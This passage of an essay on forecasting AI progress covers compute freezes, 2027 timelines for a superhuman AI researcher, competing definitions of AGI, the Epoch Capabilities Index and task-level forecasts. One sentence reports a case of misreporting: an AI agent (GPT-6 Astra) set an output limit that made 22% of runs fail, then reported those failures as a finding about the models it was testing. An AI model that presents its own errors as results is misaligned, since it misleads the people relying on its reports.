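The counts are informative, but they don't justify such a strong conclusion. If all innovations were equally valuable, losing half of them would reduce progress from 3× a year to about 1.7×, so after four years algorithms would be 9 times as efficient instead of 81 times. Innovations also differ in value. Inventing the Transformer would have taken little compute under a cap, but its advantage over LSTMs was much smaller at the model sizes a cap would allow.

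Barnett's figures also leave out a lot of compute. He counted only the experiments in published papers, not failed ideas or later tests at larger scale, and he could not include the private innovations of leading companies or improvements in post-training. On the other hand, he did not model how researchers would probably adapt to a cap by using their compute more carefully and looking for ideas that need little compute to test.

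A freeze at today's level of compute would be far less restrictive than the caps Barnett studied. Among innovations that required a non-negligible amount of compute, the amount used grew about 2.5× a year. Barnett projects a median of 10^24 FLOP by 2028, about 1/500 of the compute in the largest pretraining runs of 2026. A leading developer could therefore still run a typical experiment for years after a freeze. If experiments kept getting larger, it might be able to run fewer each year, but experiments might stop growing once training runs did.

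A cap on only the largest training run would still let developers add AI researchers. Forethought expects such a cap to be more effective than earlier estimates implied, because many new algorithms depend on scale and would be worth less at the permitted size. It also warns that letting training runs grow while trying to hold back algorithms would work badly, because scale-dependent improvements would become more obvious, and so harder to avoid discovering, as runs got larger.

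### Forecasts for 2027 and 2040

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given a superhuman AI researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

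Their main input is an AI-driven speedup of 1.7×. This is consistent with METR's figures, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Even the project's most aggressive earlier model had given a speedup that large by November 2026 less than a 4% chance. The group then made new forecasts by several methods:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
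| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speedup gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only model runs with a 1.7× speedup by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method's forecast became slower when Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a speedup of 1.2× in May 2026. The dates are less independent than they appear, because the methods draw heavily on the same recent evidence from Anthropic. Selecting the model runs that match METR's estimate also favors parameters that produce rapid automation. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of the speedup, the selected runs are the wrong ones.

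Ege Erdil, who worked on the revised Chinchilla formula, expects a longer wait. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, and both consider the difference fairly small. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but this is a broader milestone than a superhuman AI researcher, so the gap between 2027 and 2040 overstates their disagreement.

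They probably differ most on how quickly AI systems get better at research as algorithms improve on fixed compute. The AI Futures Project treats this improvement as rising research taste, which can keep progress accelerating after extra coding labor stops helping. Nobody has measured this improvement directly, and earlier technologies offer no close comparison.

The returns to research are uncertain too. Whitfill and Wu cite a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues, which found mixed evidence from several fields that λ could exceed β. That would be enough for an explosion only if labor were a good substitute for compute. If labor and compute had equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, λ would have to be more than twice β. In the worked example, raising β from 0.2 to 0.6 delayed a 1,024-fold gain by more than a decade, from under four years away to 15.

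None of the AI Futures Project's 2027 dates assumes that compute stops growing. A compute freeze would delay them. If AI already speeds up research as much as METR thinks, the delay would probably be shorter than in the project's earlier run.

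## Whether the idea of general intelligence improves forecasts

People use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for milestones that differ even more than a superhuman AI researcher and full automation, so two people who give dates for AGI may be forecasting different things.

Forecasters use the idea of general intelligence in three ways. Some treat AGI as a threshold and estimate when AI will cross it. Some place every model on one scale of general capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Others assume that a single learning process produces many skills, so progress in one area should bring progress in the rest. Each use is worthwhile only if it predicts AI capabilities more accurately than separate forecasts for separate tasks would.

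### What the definitions measure

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent as its average success across all the environments a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ))·V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

π is the agent and V is the total reward it can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

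Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence has no term for compute. An agent that calculates for a billion years before each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves instantly. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. The formula is therefore little help in forecasting what limited compute can achieve. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality is much more relevant, because it defines the best program for a given machine. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score only as theoretical background. For practical purposes, they define AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks.

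François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is not the same as intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In a much simplified form, it is the average over many tasks of

G/(P + E)

G measures how far a task differs from what the system has already encountered, P is the relevant knowledge built into it, and E is the experience it needs to master the task. If two systems end up equally skilled, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent. This definition suits questions about limited data, but it leaves out compute too.

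*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) counts an AI system as AGI if it matches a well-educated adult in ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points. The definition is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a well-tested psychological model of human abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 points for vision and none for storing new long-term memories.

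The same system can pass one of these tests and fail another. AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, yet Genewein and colleagues note that a large transformer might beat it on a particular set of benchmarks. A text-only system that could learn any new subject from a few examples would do very well on Chollet's definition, but it could not score above 80% on the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, because vision and hearing make up a fifth of the total. A developer might also reach 100% on their definition by training a model on vast numbers of examples of each ability, but Chollet would attribute the resulting skill to the training data rather than to intelligence.

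GPT-6 Astra is a real case of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. According to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said at the launch that AGI had arrived. But the ARC Prize team, which runs the test, cautioned that such a score does not prove general intelligence, according to MindStudio, a software company. The games test how quickly a finished model learns something new, so the score leaves out the enormous amount of data OpenAI used to train it, which Chollet's formula would include.

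### AGI as a threshold

By Brockman's standard, AGI arrived in 2026. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, sets a somewhat higher bar in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He requires an AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there. His standard excludes most whole jobs and all physical work, which Dettmers includes. Dettmers expects robots to follow scaling laws much like those for language models, but thinks that data from the physical world cost too much to collect. The three could agree about what current models can do and still disagree about whether AGI arrives in 2026, in 2027 or never.

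In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that the date AGI arrives would not matter much. If a company announced that it had built AGI, they say, businesses and governments would not know what to do differently, because the effects of AI depend on adoption, which can take decades. This is a good reason not to treat a date for AGI as a date for economic change, but a weaker objection to forecasting capabilities, which can improve long before most companies use them.

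Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) want researchers to stop treating AGI as their main goal. They object, among other things, that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus and that "generality" lets developers put off deciding what a system is for. They recommend more specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. Their subject is research priorities, but the point about consensus applies directly to forecasting. If a survey averages predicted dates from people who define AGI differently, the result is not a forecast of any particular event.

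Genewein and colleagues see intelligence as a continuum, with AGI at roughly the level of one person and superintelligence above that of large groups of experts. They think nobody needs a precise threshold for either, because as long as the two are far apart, researchers can study how AI might get from one to the other. That is reasonable for a study of long-term possibilities, but a forecaster who has to name the year AI will reach one of these levels still needs to know what would count as reaching it.

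A better argument for the threshold concerns breadth. Genewein and colleagues expect AI to speed up its own development most if it can automate AI research fully, and warn that tasks which still need people could become bottlenecks. Suppose AI does a share s of a research team's work 100 times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old speed. The whole project then speeds up by

1/((1 − s) + s/100)

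If AI does 90% of the work, the project goes about 9 times as fast. At 99% it goes 50 times as fast, and at 100% it goes 100 times as fast. The last few tasks therefore have a disproportionately large effect on speed, which a forecaster who looks only at average performance would miss.

But the calculation depends on which tasks AI still cannot do, which is a reason to keep a list of them. In June 2026, Epoch AI proposed such a list for AI research. The AI Futures Project's "superhuman AI researcher" threshold also depends on breadth, but people inside a company could check whether AI had reached it. General intelligence is too vague to add anything to such a forecast.

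### How well one number describes a model

The ECI avoids the problem of a threshold by ranking models without deciding which of them are generally intelligent. Its underlying formula, from the *Rosetta Stone* paper by Ho and colleagues, is

score = σ(α·(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is large if the questions on a benchmark are all about equally hard, because scores then rise quickly once a model is good enough. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and one two units above scores 88%.

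Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so the average model had scores on only about seven benchmarks. They chose a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. They could compare models that had no benchmark in common because other models linked the benchmarks by having scores on more than one.

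A formula with a single number for each model fitted the data well, explaining 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors were systematic, though. Claude models did better than predicted at SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse at a geography test that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

A general capability score is useful to forecasters mainly if it predicts results on tests that were not used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with published METR time horizons to estimate how the horizon rises with the general score, then predicted the horizons of the other 40%. The predictions had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 when they used individual benchmarks instead. The general score is therefore a better guide to results on an unfamiliar test than a typical benchmark is.

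Part of this success is easy to achieve. Epoch AI points out that METR's results cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models released so many years apart rank similarly on almost any test. For the same reason, the median rank correlation between benchmarks, 0.73, probably exaggerates how much the benchmarks have in common. The correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between those of different kinds. Comparing only models released within the same few months would be a harder test of the general score.

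The scale also allows checkable forecasts. In March 2026, traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* thought the year's highest ECI score would most likely fall between 170 and 175, and gave that range a 29% chance. By November the record was 174.

Points on the scale are hard to interpret, however. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of each interval depends on the statistical model's assumptions. If Epoch AI replaced the S-shaped curve with a different one, the AI models might keep the same order while the gaps between them changed, and steady progress could look like an acceleration. Epoch AI warns that a score means nothing in isolation and that useful abilities need not rise in proportion to it. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to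 roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Forecasters who predict ECI points need a conversion like this, and it may change.

### How many abilities lie behind the scores

Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They use factor analysis to find how few underlying quantities could account for this pattern. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers, called the first principal component. If AI models that do well on one test usually do well on all of them, this component accounts for most of the variation in their scores.

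Krakauer (2026) applied the method to language models in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which also cites an earlier factor analysis by Ilić and Gignac. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied it to newer and more varied benchmarks.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 | 90% |
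| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | from 2023 or later | about half |

In tests of people, the first component usually explains 40–60% of the variance in scores. The figures for AI are higher, but most companies train on similar text, and a sample that mixes old and new models contains some that are bad at everything and some that are good at everything. Both can raise the figures, so the higher figures do not show that models have a more unified intelligence.

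Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that models became more specialized once reasoning systems appeared. That is plausible, but the 64% figure comes from only four models. With so few models, the first component has to explain at least a third of the variation even if the tests are unrelated. Krakauer accepts that the data cannot confirm a second factor.

Researchers disagree even about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with the three found in a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues: reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. It attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, since an analysis can only find abilities that the tests cover.

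Epoch AI found a second component at the edge of statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The general score predicts most results well, but some of its errors recur with the same developers, and this second component helps explain why.

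### Where models with similar scores differ

The average can be a poor guide to how reliably a model handles easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered each question six times without tools. Kelly and colleagues used the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it attempted each question in a group four times.

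| Model | Correct on one attempt | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, mathematics and algorithms | All 16 correct, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 93.3% | 47.9% |

If Gemini 4 Neon's errors had been spread evenly and at random, it would have gotten all 16 answers right only 59% of the time. The real figure is much higher because most of the errors were on a few questions. Visual perception accounted for about 73% of the wrong answers.

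Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong, so the exam does not measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Individual people answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, so the best models were probably more accurate on a single attempt than one person. Each person answered a question only once, so there is no figure for human consistency.

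People and models were weak in different areas. In a larger set of candidate questions, people were most accurate at vision (84%) and least accurate at mathematics and algorithms (76%). The models scored 83% and 98% on the corresponding parts of the final exam. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) questions whether tests designed for people measure the same abilities in machines, and this result lends some support to that doubt. A model that matches an educated adult on such tests may lack abilities that nobody thought to test because every adult has them.

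Epoch AI's staff looked for unevenness in how well AI does their own work. In February 2026, Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his tasks, and the agents failed all of them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) then graded models by the standards Epoch AI applies to employees. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Both did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

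Meeting 65% of the requirements does not mean that AI can do 65% of the work, since a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes. But Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually succeeded on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates its chart-making.

The November results directly test the single scale. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Those two, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have roughly equal ECI scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch AI's tasks, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra came first and Fable 5.2 ninth. Their ECI scores could not have predicted either difference.

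Rankings also change with the kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra did best overall but was weak at software engineering. Performance can also vary widely within a single field. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which divides vision into 21 abilities, GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 and lost to weaker models in several others.

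Some weaknesses are much larger than any of these. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested tasks that require looking back and forth across an image, such as counting separate regions. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of them and people solved 96.1%. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.5, and developers can close such gaps quickly once they know about them, so this result is poor evidence about what models will be able to do in 2030. But it shows that a model can be excellent at most tests and almost useless at a task people find trivial.

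### Whether skills have a common cause

Epoch AI describes two reasons benchmark scores could rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, so developers can only improve everything at once. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers pay for all of it because customers want every ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

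The difference matters a lot if compute is limited. In the deep world, a developer under a compute cap can improve every skill by finding a better training method. In the contingent world, the developer has to divide a fixed budget for data and reinforcement learning among skills, so progress could continue on the tasks that earn the most money and stop on the rest.

There is evidence both that AI skills improve together and that they improve separately. Early large language models, trained only to predict web text, beat specialized systems at many language tasks, which is also why researchers take pretraining loss seriously as a general measure. But AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else, and Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries,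 which they would have less reason to buy if every skill improved without it.

Scores for separate fields suggest that the general trend is stronger than the differences between fields. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the estimated difficulty of each benchmark and recalculates a model's capability using only one field's benchmarks. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The best models gain 16.6 points a year, so the 6-point gap equals a little over four months of progress, which is a small error in a forecast four years ahead. However, computers can check answers in both fields, and the gaps may be wider in other fields.

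Humanity's First Exam provides stronger evidence that skills do not all respond to the same inputs. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's inference compute by having it reason less before answering, its rate of getting all 16 answers right fell by 42 points in mathematics and algorithms, but by only 3 in vision. The models' failures also did not closely follow the boundaries between abilities. The questions came in groups of four similar ones, and for the 12 best models, 61–85% of the groups with any error had errors on only one question. If the models had lacked the ability to count objects, for example, they should have failed similar counting questions together.

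That last result is also a problem for task-by-task forecasts, because even within a narrow category such as counting, forecasters cannot tell which questions a model will get wrong. The causal claim is partly right, but nobody knows how far skills carry over to work that developers have not trained models to do. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data, though outsiders rarely know what that data contained.

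### One forecast made in two ways

Suppose that from January 2027 no developer may increase the compute it uses for training or experiments. Will there be AGI by the end of 2030?

The answer is already yes by Brockman's definition, and very likely yes by Mollick's, since he thinks current models are almost there. By Dettmers's definition it depends on robots, which might be limited less by a cap on compute than by the cost of collecting physical data. The evidence from models with similar training compute suggested that the ECI would rise by at most about 8 points a year under a freeze. That would take the record from 174 to at most about 206 by the end of 2030, compared with 240 at the recent rate. But no ECI score marks the arrival of AGI, so two forecasters who expect the same systems could give probabilities of 95% and 5%, and still disagree in 2031 about who was right.

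The alternative is to forecast whether AI will be able to do particular tasks at a specified reliability and cost. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and web applications, well enough for a paying client to accept the work. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025. Claude Fable 5, released about eight months later, completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. OpenAI's own agents completed 35% of 4–8 hour tasks without help in October 2026, up from 13% in March.

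A rough forecast can assume that the log odds of success rise at a constant rate. Half the recent pace, as in the ECI estimate, is a fairly optimistic assumption for a freeze, and a quarter is more cautious. The table uses the latest figures as starting values for January 2027, as if nothing had improved by then.

| Result | Latest figure | Date at half the recent pace | Date at a quarter of the recent pace |
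|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of freelance projects | 15.8% | February 2028 | March 2029 |
| 90% of freelance projects | 15.8% | August 2029 | 2032 |
| 80% of 4–8 hour tasks at OpenAI | 35% | late 2028 | August 2030 |
| 99% of 4–8 hour tasks at OpenAI | 35% | 2031 | 2036 |

Each line is based on only two measurements, and the newer freelance results also benefited from better software around the models, so the dates are very uncertain. But they show that the disagreement is about which standard AI must meet. Under a freeze, AI would probably do half of these freelance projects by the end of 2030, while 99% reliability on a day's work would probably take longer. A reliability of 80% might satisfy a company that can check AI's work, but it might not be enough for one that wants to leave agents unsupervised.

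Cost needs a separate estimate. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. If better algorithms cut the cost of the same performance 3× a year, the cost per task would fall to about 33 cents after four years. At 1.5× a year, it would still be about $5. Either might be cheap compared with a professional's time, but the difference would matter for a task that a company runs a million times a day. These figures don't apply to physical work, which would need its own data and forecast.

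Some forecasters already work this way. For a report on AI in 2030, Epoch AI extrapolated compute, power and data, then estimated progress separately in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. Anyone can compare such forecasts with new results each year and correct the ones that are going wrong.

The single scale can help with a weakness of separate forecasts. If a freeze slowed research more than expected, every date in the table would be too early, so the four predictions in it are not independent. New tasks also have too few results to show a trend of their own. The ECI draws on dozens of benchmarks and predicts results on unfamiliar tests fairly well, so it is a sensible first estimate of how fast such a task will improve. As results for the task accumulate, they should replace that estimate, particularly if the work depends on vision, judgment or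 very high reliability.
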